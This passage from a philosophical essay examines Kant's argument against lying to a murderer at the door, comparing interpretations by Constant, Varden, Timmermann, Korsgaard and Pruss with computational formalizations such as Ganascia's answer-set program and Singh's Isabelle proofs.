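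A small change would bring the program closer to Kant. Lies work only on people who believe what others tell them, so a liar relies on the trust that universal lying would destroy. A programmer could express this by replacing the last line of the program with a narrower constraint:

```
:- maxim(i,lie), not society.
```

This removes an answer set only if you have adopted lying and nobody is trustworthy. The verdict in the three-person case is the same as before. But the program now assumes that lying cannot succeed without trust, instead of assuming that a society ought to contain trust. The new assumption is a claim about how lies work, and is close to Olson's practical reading. So Wright's first objection is fair against the program Ganascia wrote, but a programmer could meet it without adding any values. This does not settle whether Kant's own argument condemns a lie told to murderers.

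Her other objection is harder to answer completely. Ganascia did choose the trust condition, and the betrayal rule shows that a different choice would have produced the opposite verdict. If he had chosen the condition because it produced the verdict he wanted, the derivation would be worthless.

The best reply is that a trust condition assumes far less than a ranking of acts. Comparing lying with murder directly settles the hidden-friend case, but a person can agree that nobody trusts habitual liars, and that a society needs some trust, without having any opinion about the case. Constant could have agreed to both claims. Ganascia also doesn't seem to have chosen the condition to get the verdict, since he moved on to another theory because of it.

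This reply defends the trust condition better than it defends the other choices. Leaving out the listener influences the verdict as much as the trust condition does, though it looks like a harmless simplification. Part of the decisive choice in the Kantian program is made by setting the number of places in a predicate, so it is easier to miss than the decisive choice in the Aristotelian program, which has its own line and is visibly a moral judgement.

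### How general the program is

Ganascia is right that his program reaches a verdict on lying without any preferences among acts, but some of its verdicts on other acts are hard to accept. Wright mentions in passing that answer sets containing a maxim of murder involve no loss of trust. Suppose you could also respond to a question by killing whoever asked it. Everyone would then kill people who ask them questions, but nobody would lie, so everyone would count as trustworthy and the society would survive. The program would therefore let you kill the pursuers at your door but forbid you to lie to them. Some people would accept that killing in wartime, but the program would also let you kill a stranger who asked you the time.

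To exclude this, a programmer would have to add that nobody is safe among people who kill their questioners, and that a society must contain somebody safe to approach. Theft would need similar premises about property. Larroque's version would also need a new line for each kind of act, because it copies maxims through a predicate called `bind`, which defines what counts as another person doing the same thing, and the only entry is for telling. Ten kinds of wrongdoing would need at least ten new descriptions of what each would destroy if everyone did it, while an ordered list of the same ten acts needs only nine comparisons. The Kantian method therefore has no advantage in the number of premises once its scope is wide.

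Its advantage is that the programmer can assess each added premise without deciding whether theft is worse than lying, because each one describes what would happen if everybody did something. Larroque similarly says that the designer of a Kantian program does not have to specify which acts it permits or forbids, but still has to supply knowledge of causes and some ethical rules. The slides therefore describe Kant's theory as a framework for checking whether an ethical system is coherent, rather than as an ethical system itself.

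Olson claims to need even less, because the new logic evaluates maxims using only background knowledge without moral judgements. This is plausible on the practical reading, where the contradiction comes from the agent's own purpose and the programmer need not say what a good society contains. The logic does make assumptions about agents in general, for instance that nobody can will anything without being alive. But these assumptions apply to every maxim, whereas Ganascia's trust rule is useful only for lies.

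Even this advantage may not last as the program grows. A single condition has nothing to conflict with, but once there are two, every available act may violate one or the other, as happened when the program contained both the rule about liars and the rule about betrayal. Larroque shows the same problem in standard deontic logic, the basic logic of obligation, using the example of John, who is hiding from hired killers. If you ought not to lie when asked, and ought not to let John die, and John will die unless you lie, the logic yields the contradictory conclusions that John ought to die and that he ought not to. The programmer can restore a verdict by giving one condition priority over the other, but this reintroduces a ranking, though of conditions on a society instead of acts.

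*Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2025) writes the duty not to lie into its Kantian theory by hand, as the maxim `doNotLie`, instead of deriving it from a premise about trust as the 2007 program did. The newer program can assess more features of a speech act, including whether the speaker believes what he says and whether it is true.

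## Whether Kant's principle requires the denunciation

Ganascia's Kantian program requires you to tell the pursuers where your friend is. Kant defended much the same verdict in 1797, but he based it on the needs of contract law instead of testing a maxim. Philosophers still disagree about whether he meant that verdict as moral advice and whether it follows from the rest of his theory.

### Constant's challenge and Kant's reply

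Constant, in his 1796 political pamphlet *Des réactions politiques*, attributed to a "German philosopher" the view that it is a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether your friend is hiding in your house. Wood (2012), introducing Kant's essay in *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy (1797)*, reports that a German journal published a translation of the pamphlet in 1797, and that its apparent editor, Karl Friedrich Cramer, noted that Constant meant Kant. Kant accepted the charge and said that he had already taken this position in print. Timmermann (2025), in the *Introduction* to his book on the essay, finds that he had not.

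Constant argued that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible. Varden (2010), in *Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door*, takes him to mean that people could not protect themselves from violent attackers. As a solution, Constant proposed that every duty corresponds to somebody else's right, so you owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and nobody has a right to a truth that harms others.

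Constant wanted to keep the principle of truthfulness. He thought a true principle seems unworkable only when people lack an intermediate principle connecting it with actual cases. His example was the principle that laws bind only those who helped to make them. Everyone can take part directly in a small community, but in a large country the principle seems unworkable until somebody adds the intermediate principle that people may take part through representatives.

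In his reply, *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), Kant praised this remark and agreed that nobody should ever abandon a true principle. But he denied that Constant had found an intermediate principle for truthfulness. He argued that an intermediate principle may specify more precisely how another principle applies but may never add exceptions, because exceptions destroy the universality that makes something a principle.

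Kant also thought the phrase "a right to the truth" was meaningless, because if you could own the truth as you own a coat, whether a statement was true would depend on your will. This is a little unfair to Constant, who evidently meant a right to hear what the speaker believes, which doesn't let anyone decide what is true.

### Kant's argument, step by step

Kant does not number his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows.

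1. You cannot avoid answering yes or no.
2. A lie is an intentionally false statement to another person, whether or not it harms anybody.
3. Anyone who lies does what he can to make people stop believing statements in general.
4. If people stopped believing statements, all contractual rights would lose their force.
5. So every lie wrongs humanity in general, even if it wrongs no particular person.
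6. Nothing can justify a wrong to humanity in general.
7. So you may not lie, and since you have to answer, you must say that your friend is in the house.

The definition of lying in step 2 is broad. Jurists of the time counted a false statement as a lie only if it harmed somebody. Timmermann explains that Kant accepted a similar distinction between lies and innocent false statements in his early lectures but rejected it in his later publications. Kant may define the word as he likes, but the more statements his definition covers, the harder it is to show that making them is always wrong.

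If step 3 describes the effect of a single lie, it is false. A murderer who finds out that you misled him is unlikely to stop believing other people in general. Kant's wording, that you destroy trust "so far as in me lies", suggests that he was thinking of what would happen if everybody had the right you claim. But you claim only a right to lie to someone who forces an answer out of you in order to kill. If everybody had that right, murderers would have a reason to distrust the answers they extort, but merchants could still trust their customers.

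Step 4 is plausible if people stop believing each other altogether. But Kant goes further and says that the laws of contract would become uncertain and useless if they admitted even the smallest exception. Adam Smith had already discussed a case, retold by Timmermann, that suggests otherwise. A highwayman threatens to kill a traveller unless the traveller promises him money. Smith thought it would be absurd for a judge to enforce the promise, although he thought a gentleman should feel some obligation to pay. Courts today generally refuse to enforce promises extorted by threats, and people still sign contracts. An exception for answers extorted by murderers seems no more dangerous.

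Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, calls the argument about contracts "woefully inadequate philosophically". He adds that it was not Kant's own, since the theologian Johann David Michaelis had published it in 1750.

A better argument for step 5 needs no prediction about trust. Nisenbaum (2025), in *Getting at the Root of Evil*, quotes it from the legal philosopher Jacob Weinrib. In Kant's theory, public rights come from the united will of the people. People cannot have a united will if each is entitled to say one thing to the others and mean another, so a right to deceive would contradict the source of rights. Nisenbaum objects that the murderer also attacks this united will, by violating another person's freedom, and that Kant overlooks this. The objection seems right, because Weinrib's argument explains why fellow citizens cannot be entitled to deceive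 each other when they decide something together, but a murderer hunting his victim is not deciding anything with you.

### From a general wrong to no exceptions

Even if every lie wrongs humanity in general, it follows only that there is always something wrong with lying. Kant needs another premise to show that lying is never permissible, because an act can be permissible even when there is something wrong with it. For example, you may break a lunch appointment to pull a child out of a river, even though you let somebody down.

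Kant says that a wrong to humanity in general is much worse than an injustice to an individual, because a person can commit an injustice without acting on any principle, whereas someone who claims a right to lie makes wrongdoing his principle. This may be a fair complaint about a person who lies whenever it suits him. But someone who would lie only to save a life from a murderer also has a principle, and Kant has not shown that it is a bad one. His premise also ranks one kind of wrong as worse than another, and Ganascia admired Kant's theory because it did without such preferences.

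The remark that exceptions destroy universality conflates two senses of "universal". A rule can be universal because it applies to everybody, or because it applies in all circumstances. "Everyone may lie to a murderer to save his victim" is universal in the first sense, since it gives no one a privilege. A legal example in Wright's *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* illustrates the distinction. One statute requires courts to punish anyone who intentionally kills, another forbids them to punish minors, and a minor has killed somebody. A court can resolve the conflict by limiting the first statute to adults, and the limited statute still treats all killers of the same age alike.

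Kant would reply that truthfulness, unlike a statute, is a duty that allows no limits. He says that a man who is asked whether he intends to tell the truth, and who wants to consider possible exceptions before he answers, is already a potential liar. That is a good reason not to trust a man who keeps his exceptions to himself, but a weaker objection to someone who announced long ago that he would lie to murderers and to nobody else.

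It is also hard to say when a clause counts as an exception. Constant's clause about people with a right to the truth is an exception to the principle "do not make false statements". But if the principle is "do not lie", and a lie is defined as a false statement to somebody entitled to the truth, the clause is part of the definition and the principle has no exceptions. Both versions permit the same acts. Kant's own early distinction between lies and innocent falsehoods also put the restriction in the definition of a lie.

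Your friend might also seem to have a claim on you. The English writer Samuel Johnson, whom Timmermann quotes, thought you may mislead the murderer because you have a previous obligation not to betray a man to him. Kant answers that a truthful statement may harm your friend but does not wrong him. He calls the harm an accident because, in his view, truthfulness is an unconditional duty, so you weren't free to choose what to say. But this assumes that the duty is unconditional, which is the question at issue. If it has an exception for murderers, you were free to lie, and your friend may have a complaint.

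Elsewhere Kant denies that two duties can ever conflict. Wright quotes the passage and takes it to mean that a legal system must remove its conflicts, since lawmakers do create them. She imagines a town that puts up a stop sign in front of a military base where the law forbids stopping. Even if real duties never conflict, this doesn't determine which of two apparent duties must give way. You could conclude either that you have no duty to protect your friend by lying or that you have no duty to be truthful to the murderer.

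### The friend who slips out

Kant's most notorious argument concerns bad luck. Suppose you tell the murderer that your friend is not at home, unaware that your friend has already slipped out, and the murderer meets him while leaving and kills him. Kant says that a court could hold you responsible for the death, because if you had told the truth, the murderer might have searched the house and neighbours might have arrived in time to seize him. But if you tell the truth, Kant says, a court could not hold you responsible, even if your friend dies.

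Varden gives a sympathetic explanation of the difference. Suppose a stranger asks you for directions, you lie, and he walks into a dangerous part of town where somebody robs him. You neither intended nor expected the robbery, but you are partly responsible because he was acting on false information you gave him. On this account, lying to the murderer likewise makes you partly responsible for what he does next, whereas telling him the truth does not.

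Even if this is correct, it shows only that lying is risky for the liar. Someone could accept the risk of prosecution and lie anyway, as a driver might speed to a hospital with a dying passenger and pay the fine. The argument also doesn't help with Ganascia's version of the case, because he stipulates that you know a true answer will lead to the murder. Kant's argument depends on your not knowing whether your friend is still in the house or what will happen after you answer.

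### Reading the essay as philosophy of law

Some philosophers think Kant's essay does not tell you what to do when a murderer questions you. Kant limits the discussion to what he calls "right", meaning duties that a state could in principle enforce, and sets ethics aside. Varden reads him as asking how a court should treat someone who lied or told the truth to a murderer. The court may not punish you for telling the truth, because you have no legal duty to lie to protect someone who takes refuge in your house. If you lie and the lie leads to harm, the court may hold you responsible.

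This makes better sense of several things in the text. Kant says that the liar does not wrong the murderer, who is forcing him to speak. In the *Doctrine of Right*, a work on legal philosophy from the same year, Kant goes further and allows people to say true or false things to each other, because listeners are free not to believe them. According to Varden, a lie as such wrongs a particular person only if it defames somebody or helps to obtain a contract. Other lies are what Kant calls formal wrongs, which conflict with the conditions for living together under law but take nothing from anyone. Varden thinks that the state may punish a purely formal wrong only when somebody lies to a public official or while acting as one.

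Telling the truth is not always innocent on this reading. If your friend asked whether you would lie for him and you said yes without meaning it, Varden thinks you become an accomplice when you tell the murderer where your friend is, but that the law should not punish you if you meant it and lost your nerve when the murderer arrived.

The difference between a murderer and an official matters for Ganascia's version, which takes place in occupied France. A Gestapo officer claims to act for the state, and citizens normally may not lie to officials. Varden argues that the Nazis were not a public authority in Kant's sense, because they took away the basic rights of large groups of people, and Kant calls power without law or freedom barbarism. Since nobody can deal with others rightfully under such a regime, she concludes that people had no duty not to lie to Nazis. If she is right, Kant's legal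 theory does not require the denunciation in the setting Ganascia chose to make it vivid. Kant never discussed such a regime in the essay, however, so Varden is extending his theory, and her argument does not change the formal wrong of lying to an ordinary murderer in a lawful country.

Allen Wood narrows the duty differently, to declarations, meaning statements on which other people are legally entitled to rely, such as testimony under oath. An answer shouted at a murderer doesn't seem to be one of these, and in a summary of a later discussion Wood questions whether the example fits the principles that Kant applies to it. Timmermann thinks that Kant used "declaration" in an older sense, in which you make one whenever you reveal what is in your mind. *Wie lautet die formale Rechtspflicht zur Wahrhaftigkeit* (*Kant-Studien*, 2025) also rejects Wood's interpretation and concludes that the duty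 covers "necessary statements in general". This fits Kant's repeated references to statements that one cannot avoid. It makes the legal duty much narrower than a duty never to lie, but the duty still forbids you to lie to protect your friend, because an answer that the murderer forces out of you is a statement you cannot avoid.

### Taking Kant at his word

Timmermann reads the prohibition literally. He agrees that the essay is about law, but denies that this makes the prohibition less strict, because a lie that violates a duty of right is morally impermissible overall, regardless of what ethics adds. Kant's ethics also prohibits lying on further grounds. In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, the ethical companion to the *Doctrine of Right*, he treats any untruthful declaration as a way of degrading oneself. Kant also points out that in the Bible evil enters the world with a lie, before Cain murders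 his brother.

Some philosophers have also tried to explain away Kant's strictness. H. J. Paton blamed it on the bad temper of a man of 73, but the strict view appears in too many of Kant's later works for one outburst to explain it. Wood regards some of Kant's statements about lying as rhetorical exaggerations meant to have a good effect on his readers. Timmermann replies that Kant would then have been lying by his own definition, since he counted it as a lie to assert without qualification something you don't fully believe. This reply works only if Kant expected his readers to take the exaggeration literally.

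One can accept that Kant meant what he wrote and still disagree with him. Mertens (2016), in *On Kant's Duty to Speak the Truth*, also reads truthfulness as a strict legal duty, which Kant thought necessary for any lawful state, but considers the position indefensible. Sánchez Polo (2026), reviewing Timmermann's book in *Between formal wrongs and fatal truths*, finds Kant's view harder to dismiss after reading the book, but thinks it leaves the reader with the same tension that began the debate.

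In *The Murderer at the Door: What Kant Should Have Said* (2009), Michael Cholbi argues that Kantian ethics can require the lie. He starts from the duty to preserve your own life. If an unjust attacker threatens to kill you and only a lie will stop him, this duty can require you to lie. Your life as a rational being has no more value than anyone else's, so if you must lie to protect yourself, you must also lie to protect an innocent friend.

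The second half of this argument is attractive, because it would be odd for a Kantian to allow a lie to protect oneself but forbid one to protect others. The first half is more doubtful. Kant discusses the duty to preserve oneself mainly as a prohibition on suicide, and a person who answers a murderer truthfully is not killing himself. Kant also describes a man whose ruler threatens to execute him unless he gives false evidence against someone honourable, and expects us to see that the man could refuse and die. So Kant did not think survival justifies every lie. Cholbi could reply that this lie would destroy an innocent person, while a lie to the murderer saves one. His argument is best understood as a correction of Kant, as his title suggests. Christine Korsgaard, another Kantian, also has to revise Kant's view to permit the lie.

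### Silence, evasion and misleading truths

A prohibition on lying leaves you free to say nothing. The essayist Thomas De Quincey mocked Kant for making it a duty to point out the victim's hiding place, but Timmermann notes that Kant never asked anybody to volunteer it. The prohibition requires you to say "yes" only because Kant adds the assumption that you cannot avoid answering yes or no.

Older writers who prohibited lying relied heavily on the other possibilities. Augustine tells of a bishop named Firmus, who was hiding a man from the emperor's messengers. Firmus told them he would neither lie nor betray the man, and kept to this under torture. Augustine saw that the case is harder if the pursuers ask whether the man is in a particular place, since refusing to answer would give him away. He advised saying that you know where the man is but will never reveal it.

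Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who discussed the case in 1798 independently of Kant, also prohibited the lie. As Nisenbaum explains, Fichte would have you tell the murderer that you owe him no answer, advise him to give up his plan, and warn him that otherwise you will defend his victim. Fichte did not think you had to answer, even though he believed in a general duty to give people information they need for their plans, which would seem to favour the murderer far more than a duty not to lie does.

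The householder could also say something true but misleading. In a well-known story, pursuers on a river failed to recognise Saint Athanasius and asked him where the traitor Athanasius was. He answered that Athanasius was not far away, and they rowed on. His answer was true, so it was not a lie by Kant's definition. Sánchez Polo reports that Timmermann considers such answers as a way for the householder to protect his friend without lying.

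The table compares the possible answers when the murderer asks whether your friend is in the house, as he is.

| Answer | Is it a lie by Kant's definition? | Does it answer yes or no? |
|---|---|---|
| "No." | yes | yes |
| "Yes." | no | yes |
| "I won't tell you." | no | no |
| "I saw him in the market this morning." | no, if you did | no |

Kant's stipulation removes the last two rows. It also rules out saying that you don't know, on the ground that your friend might have left by now, because, as Varden points out, Kant wants the truth to the best of your knowledge. Timmermann explains the stipulation by supposing that the murderer threatens to kill you too unless you say yes or no. But you can still refuse under such a threat, although it is dangerous. Firmus refused under torture, and Kant thought that the man threatened with execution could refuse to give false evidence. If you refuse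 and the murderer kills you, you have neither lied nor denounced anyone, so Kant's argument gives no reason to condemn you.

You can answer "yes" and still shout for the neighbours, block the stairs or fight. Kant's own story depends on neighbours who arrive in time. Giving a true answer is still a denunciation in the sense that matters here, but it isn't the same as helping the murderer to find his victim.

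Kant therefore believed that you must not lie, even here, and he accepted the denunciation only where a lie was the sole alternative. The texts support no stronger account of his view. His argument does not establish even the prohibition, because he never shows that if a lie wrongs humanity in general, the duty not to lie has no exceptions. He also does not apply the Formula of Universal Law in the essay, so the formula may still permit lying to a murderer to save a friend.

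## How the description of the act decides the verdict

The Formula of Universal Law tests maxims, and you have to describe an act before you have a maxim to test, so the verdict can depend on the description you choose. If you tell the Gestapo that the friend hiding in your house is not there, you are lying, but you are also lying to a murderer, misleading a policeman, protecting a guest and saying a few words in French. All of these descriptions are true. The act fails the test when described as lying, because if everybody lied, nobody would believe anybody. It passes when described as saying a few words in French, because everybody could do that without difficulty.

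Anscombe (1958) objected in *Modern Moral Philosophy* that Kant's test is of no use until somebody specifies which descriptions of an act are relevant. She thought Kant felt so strongly about lying that it never occurred to him to describe a lie as anything but simply a lie, for example as a lie told in particular circumstances. She made the same objection to Mill, who wanted people to follow whichever useful rule covers an act, because one can describe almost any act so that several such rules cover it.

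Her best-known example comes from her book *Intention*. As O'Neill (2004) retells it in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, a man moving his arm up and down pumps water into a cistern and so poisons the people in a villa, who are war criminals. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, tests two descriptions of this single act against Kant's formula. The maxim of moving an arm passes, because everybody can do that, but the maxim of fatally poisoning the inhabitants of a house leads to a contradiction.

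O'Neill doubts that the problem is special to Kant. Anyone who judges an act as an act of some kind has to choose the kind, including the Aristotelians whom Anscombe preferred. Ganascia's Aristotelian program supports O'Neill's point, since somebody had to choose to write that a true answer leads to a murder rather than that it assists the police. But a programmer who writes an explicit ranking expects to make such choices. The problem is more serious for a formal principle, because people value formal principles for not requiring these choices.

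### Lying to a liar

Kantians who want to permit the lie usually look for a more specific maxim. Korsgaard (1986) makes the best-known attempt in *The Right to Lie*. Like Olson, she uses the practical reading of the formula, under which a lie passes only if it would still achieve its purpose when everybody told it. Listeners believe lies because most people in the same situation tell the truth, so lying in general fails the test. A false story told as a joke passes, because it can amuse people who don't believe it.

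The murderer at the door is a special case because he is probably deceiving you already. He can't hope to find his victim by asking you if he admits that he wants to kill him, so he has to suppose that you don't know who he is. Suppose everybody lies to murderers who ask for their victims. Even if he knows about this practice, he thinks you take him for an ordinary caller and expects a truthful answer, so your lie still works. Korsgaard thinks you could even announce the policy in advance, as long as you say only that you will give whatever answer conceals the truth. A murderer who knew that you always said the opposite of the truth could work out where his victim was.

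A murderer might also ask his question without giving any reason. Korsgaard replies that people assume such a question has an innocent explanation, like a family emergency. If the murderer knows this and relies on it, she counts that as deception too.

She admits that the maxim doesn't pass the test straightforwardly and says it "evades" universalization. What everybody else does cannot change what this man expects from you, because he is wrong about what you know.

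The same reasoning has another consequence, which Korsgaard discusses herself. A philanthropist pretends to be conducting a survey so that he can find people who meet his criteria and give them money. You don't meet the criteria, but you know what he is doing and could get the money by lying. Because he thinks you don't know this, your lie would work even if everybody told it. Korsgaard accepts that she cannot show this lie to be impermissible, although she sees no good reason to tell it and would rather you told him that you had found him out. Many people would say that taking the money is simply wrong, so her maxim still leads to an unpopular verdict, though it avoids the earlier one.

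This happens because Korsgaard's argument concerns the murderer's method and not his purpose. The planned murder plays no part in it, just as it played no part in Ganascia's Kantian program. The argument therefore shows only that you may lie to the murderer, while most people think you ought to. To show that you ought to lie, Korsgaard adds a duty to help others and a duty of self-respect, under which you should not let somebody use your honesty as a tool for evil.

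Korsgaard's best-known argument also fails if the murderer announces his aim, because he would then expect you to follow the general practice of lying to murderers and wouldn't believe you. Korsgaard says you should refuse to answer such a man. Ganascia's version of the hidden-friend case is much closer to this one, since people in occupied France had a good idea why the Gestapo were looking for somebody. Her argument therefore does not cover his version.

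She does allow you to lie if a murderer forces an answer out of you, which fits Ganascia's stipulation that you must answer. But she justifies that lie as a kind of self-defence rather than by universalizing a maxim. Kant similarly called a lie told under such pressure "a weapon of defense" in his lectures.

### One principle for ordinary life and another for evil

The argument from self-defence draws on the Formula of Humanity, another version of the categorical imperative. The formula requires you to treat humanity, in yourself and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Korsgaard takes this to forbid treating people in any way they could not possibly agree to.

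Suppose Jan knows Karli's promise to repay her is false, and gives Karli the money anyway. Jan is then making a gift, or pretending to accept a promise. She isn't accepting a false promise, because a false promise deceives only someone who doesn't know it is false. In this sense nobody can agree to being deceived. The Formula of Humanity therefore condemns every lie, including a lie to a murderer, and is stricter than the Formula of Universal Law, though Kant thought the two were equivalent.

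Korsgaard keeps both the Formula of Humanity and the Formula of Universal Law but uses them differently. She borrows John Rawls's distinction between ideal theory, which assumes that everybody acts justly, and non-ideal theory, which deals with injustice. On her view, you should live up to the Formula of Humanity in ordinary life. When doing so would make you a tool of evil, it becomes a goal to work towards, and you may resist a liar with a lie. The Formula of Universal Law still applies in the worst circumstances, because nothing can justify doing what other people in your position could not also do. This would explain why somebody might regret having to deceive even a murderer, though the lie was right.

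The theory is attractive, but it is more complicated than Kant's because somebody has to decide when circumstances are evil enough to set the ideal aside. The Formula of Humanity helps, since it condemns murder, but it also condemns the philanthropist's trick, which Korsgaard calls a very trivial case of evil. She hopes for rules about which parts of the ideal matter most, but only outlines them. She thinks even this is better than the common view that one may break a rule when the consequences are very bad, because that view leaves unclear how bad they must be.

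### "Murderers" and "people you believe are murderers"

Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, replies that even a murderer who conceals his intent can tell that you are lying. Suppose it is a universal law that people lie to murderers who ask where their victims are. The murderer knows this law and knows that he is a murderer, whatever you think of him. He can infer that you will lie, so he doesn't believe you, which makes the maxim self-defeating.

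Korsgaard's result requires the slightly different maxim of lying to people you *believe* are murderers. The murderer thinks you don't know what he is, so he expects the truth even if everyone follows this maxim. The verdict on the same lie to the same man therefore depends on whether the maxim mentions your beliefs.

Pruss argues that maxims normally do not mention the agent's beliefs. Somebody who values learning from the wise wants teachers who actually are wise, and would want to know if he had chosen a fool. Similarly, somebody who lies to murderers would want a friend to tell him if the man at the door is only a postman. This seems right as an account of what people care about.

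But Pruss's conclusion needs a further premise, because people can follow a policy of lying to murderers only when they recognize one. If everybody followed the policy, a murderer in disguise would still hear the truth. Pruss replies that Kant meant a law of nature, under which people would automatically lie to every murderer, including those they take for postmen. Kant does compare universal laws to laws of nature, but it is strange to test a policy by imagining people doing something that nobody could do by following it. If the test is instead to imagine everybody following the policy as well as they can, Korsgaard is right about the murderer who hides his aim.

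### A computer proof that you may lie

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, tried to reproduce Korsgaard's result with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs and can find some itself. She added Kant's formula to an existing logic of obligation. A maxim in her system has three parts, written (C, A, G), and means "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". In her main definitions, M is the maxim (C, A, G), s is a person, and a world is a way things could be.

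```
s wills M:                  at every world, if C holds, then s does A
M is effective for s:       at every world, G holds exactly when s wills M
M is not universalizable:   at every world, if everybody wills M,
                            then M is not effective for s
```

Under the formula, a well-formed maxim is prohibited if it is not universalizable. Singh calls a maxim well-formed if its circumstances don't already contain the act or the goal. In her example of a maxim that is not well-formed, eating breakfast is the circumstance, the act and the goal all at once. Singh added the well-formedness condition because she found the formula inconsistent without it.

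Her argument against lying resembles Kant's argument against false promises. To lie is to say something you know is false in order to achieve a goal that requires somebody to believe it. She assumes that if everybody tells a particular falsehood, nobody believes it. So if everybody willed the maxim, the lie would not achieve its goal, and the maxim is therefore prohibited.

In her version of the murderer case, Bill comes to the door looking for Sara, who is at home. Singh takes three assumptions from Korsgaard:

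1. Your lie protects Sara only if Bill believes that she is out.
2. If Bill thinks you are lying about something, he doesn't believe you.
3. If everybody wills a maxim, and Bill thinks you believe you are in its circumstances, he expects you to do what it says.

Bill thinks you don't know that there is a murderer at the door. Under the third assumption, he therefore has no reason to expect a lie, so the lie can work. Singh calls this assumption the heaviest of the three. Isabelle verified her proofs that the lie is permissible and that lying in general is prohibited.

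However, neither proof follows the argument it is meant to represent. According to a comment in the murderer proof, it uses none of the common-sense assumptions. The printed proof that lying is prohibited also doesn't use the definition of a lie or the assumption about trust, so the same steps would prohibit opening an umbrella to stay dry.

The fault appears to lie in the definition of a well-formed maxim, which requires the statements "if C, then G" and "if C, then s does A" to be false at every world. In standard logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. A maxim is then well-formed only if the circumstances always hold, the person never does the act, and the goal never comes about. Since the person never does the act, it is never true that everybody wills the maxim. The definition of "not universalizable" concerns only what happens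 if everybody wills the maxim, so every well-formed maxim meets it automatically, and the formula prohibits them all.

Singh also proves that you may lie to Bill, but that proof uses only two premises, that the murderer's maxim is well-formed and that there is a murderer at the door. Neither premise is about your maxim. The two premises most likely contradict each other, which would explain the proof, since anything follows from a contradiction.

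The argument about trust could succeed under a weaker definition, which requires only that the circumstances fail to guarantee the act or the goal, but this would not establish that lying to Bill is permitted. The formula states only when a maxim is prohibited, so if a solver finds no prohibition on the lie, the question of permission remains open.

Singh also compared her system with the bare logic of obligation and with a formalization that Moshe Kroy published in 1976. She used eight tests, such as whether obligations can contradict each other and whether the system can prohibit natural acts like killing. The bare logic passed none, Kroy's version passed two, and hers passed all eight. But she used the tests while developing her own system, and a system that prohibits too much could pass them all, because none of them checks whether harmless maxims are permitted.

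### Leaving the circumstances out

Because Singh's maxims include circumstances, people can tailor them. She gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." If everybody acted on this maxim, only people called John Doe would lie, trust would survive, and the lie would still bring in money. The maxim passes, although it is plainly bad. Philosophers call this the tailoring objection. Singh could exclude the name by declaring it morally irrelevant, but she would then need a definition of moral relevance, which she leaves to future work.

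Olson's maxims contain only an act and a purpose, so they have no circumstances to tailor. To generalize a maxim, the logic replaces the agent, and any name in the purpose, with "everyone", and replaces a name that occurs only in the act with "someone". So under the law for Karli's maxim, everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to someone, not to Jan in particular.

Olson's proof that Karli may not do this uses three pieces of background knowledge. Somebody besides Karli wants money to travel. A promise to repay gets you the money only if the other person believes it. And people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

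1. Karli wills the universal law. Since somebody else wants money to travel, it follows that somebody makes a false promise.
2. In this logic, a person who wills something also wills whatever follows from it. So Karli wills a world in which nobody believes promises to repay.
3. In that world a false promise doesn't get anybody money, so she wills that her own promise will not work.
4. By acting on her maxim, she also wills that her promise will work.
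5. Nobody can consistently will both, so the maxim is impermissible.

The third piece of background knowledge is very strong, since it means a single false promise anywhere would stop everybody from believing promises. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional failures, and plans to add terms like "few" and "most" to the logic.

Olson does not apply the logic to the hidden friend. The derivation below is not in the paper, but it follows the proof about Karli as closely as possible.

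```
maxim:  you lie to the pursuer so that your friend stays hidden
law:    for all x and y, if x wills that y stays hidden,
        then x lies to someone
```

We assume that somebody else is also trying to keep a person hidden, and that your lie works only if the pursuer believes it. We still have to specify when he believes it.

| The pursuer believes your answer | In the imagined world | The lie is |
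|---|---|---|
| only if nobody lies to anybody | he believes nobody | impermissible |
| only if people who are hiding somebody tell the truth | he doesn't believe you | impermissible |
| whenever he thinks you take him for an ordinary caller | he still believes you | permissible |

The principle, the maxim and the law are the same in every row. The premise about what the pursuer believes decides the result.

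The premise in the first row corresponds to Olson's premise about promises. It is false in the real world, where people ask strangers for directions and believe them even though some people lie. The last row represents Korsgaard's murderer, who hides his aim. In Olson's logic, a maxim counts as impermissible unless someone can prove otherwise, so to confirm that the lie is permissible in this case, one has to show that no contradiction follows. One can show this by describing a consistent world in which people lie to disguised pursuers, the pursuers believe them, and the fugitives stay hidden.

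The middle row seems to fit the Gestapo best, because they come openly. If you also have to answer, as Ganascia stipulates, the denunciation is required again.

Even that premise may be too simple. Suppose one household in a hundred is hiding somebody, and every household says no when asked, the one by lying and the rest truthfully. An officer who hears "no" learns nothing from it, but there is still a 99% chance that the answer is true. If searches take time, he may well move on to the next house, in which case the lie has worked even though everybody in your position tells it. If a neighbour has informed on you, the officer will probably search. Belief is all or nothing in the logic, so a programmer has to decide which of these situations counts as believing you.

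Leaving out the circumstances also does not fully prevent tailoring. The law above refers only to lying to "someone", so it omits the fact that the man is a pursuer. A programmer who wanted to keep that fact could define "lying to a pursuer" as a separate kind of act, just as Olson treats a false promise as a separate kind of promise. The circumstance would then be part of the act's name, and someone would have to decide which kinds of act should have their own names.

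### Choosing a description

Defenders of the formula therefore face a dilemma over how much detail a maxim may contain. If it may contain any true detail, almost every act passes. Pruss imagines a man who wants to kill his noisy neighbour under the maxim of murdering piano players who live in south-facing third-storey flats, trained as accountants, and are 181.223904 cm tall. Everybody could act on this maxim, since it may pick out only one victim. But if a maxim may contain only the bare act, a lie to the Gestapo is simply a lie, and the formula again gives the verdict that people reject.

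There is no obvious place to stop between these extremes, because each new detail can reverse the verdict. Vaccarino Bremner takes an example from the particularist Jonathan Dancy. Causing somebody pain is wrong, but it is not wrong if the pain is a lawful punishment for a recognized offence. If the court convicted the person unjustly, it is wrong again.

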